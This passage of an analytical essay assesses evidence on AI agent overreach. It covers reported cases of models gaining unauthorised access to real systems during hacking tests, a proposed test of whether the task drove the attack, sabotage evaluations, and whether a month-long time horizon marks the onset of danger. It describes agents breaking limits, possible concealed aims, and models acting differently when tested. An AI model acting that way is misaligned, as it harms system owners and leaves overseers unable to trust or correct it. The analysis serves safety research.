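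Anthropic describes four other cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet connection. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as bad or worse. Dividing by that total wouldn't give a rate of misbehaviour, because the search was deliberately broad and many of the transcripts may have offered no opportunity for this kind of harm. The 9 in 43 from AISI's tests isn't a general rate either, because the test asked for hacking and the usual safeguards were off. In its first report on the incident, AISI said it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

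The July incident also shows a limitation of the hot mess measure. Behaviour can score as highly incoherent because it varies from run to run, even if it is purposeful within a run. If we score each run 1 for unsanctioned action and 0 for none, the correct score is always 0 and the average is 9/43, or about 0.21. The squared bias is then about 0.044 and the variance about 0.166, so the incoherence is 79%. By that measure the misconduct was mostly noise, but the worst run was an organised attempt, with several steps that served one purpose.

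All of this is consistent with an agent overreaching within one task. In the case AISI treats as most severe, the agent was trying to get the data the testers had asked for, and the published findings don't show it pursuing anything beyond the test. An experimenter could check this with a version of the devaluation test, by rerunning the case in simulation and giving the agent the protected data by another route halfway through its attack. If the agent dropped the attack, the assigned task was probably driving it. If it carried on, the attack might have become a goal in itself, or the agent might have been continuing a pattern in its own record.

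There is less evidence about concealed aims. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research on AI safety, and confirmed no cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a tester sees no sabotage in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 300 clean runs, that is one run in a hundred. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which a model with a concealed aim would not do.

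### Dating danger by a one-month threshold

A forecast that treats a one-month time horizon as the start of danger dates the risk of overreach too late. The worst run in AISI's tests lasted a little over a day, and the mechanism doesn't require even that much time.

Longer tasks do give an agent more occasions to overreach. Suppose each obstacle has a 1% chance of leading the agent to break a limit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in a task with k obstacles is

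1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is about 10% for 10 obstacles and 63% for 100. The risk per task increases steadily, with no jump at a month. The number of tasks matters as much as their length, because a hundred thousand short tasks with one obstacle each would produce about a thousand breaches. In reality the chances won't be independent, since agents tend to repeat the same behaviour on the same task. But that makes a sharp threshold at any particular length no more likely.

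Long tasks may allow worse breaches, because an agent that works unsupervised for weeks can build on its first breach before anyone looks. When this risk arrives depends on how often people check the work, so a company that checks once a month could face it earlier than one that checks every day.

A one-month horizon matters most for harm that requires a month of connected work without human help. Even for such harm, the measured horizon may be misleading. The longest projects by AI agents relied on supports, such as proof checkers, that people provide for goals they have chosen. An agent pursuing a goal that nobody assigned would have to do without most of them, or build its own and risk being noticed. Its horizon for that goal could therefore be much shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks, and closer to the few hours that OpenAI found on less clearly defined research work. If so, extrapolations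 from METR's tasks would predict month-long misaligned projects sooner than they would arrive.

An aim that comes from training could partly make up for this, because the system would still have it in each new session, even without notes. Whether training produces such aims depends on what developers reward and how they correct the system. A system with a one-hour horizon might have such an aim even if a system with a one-year horizon does not.
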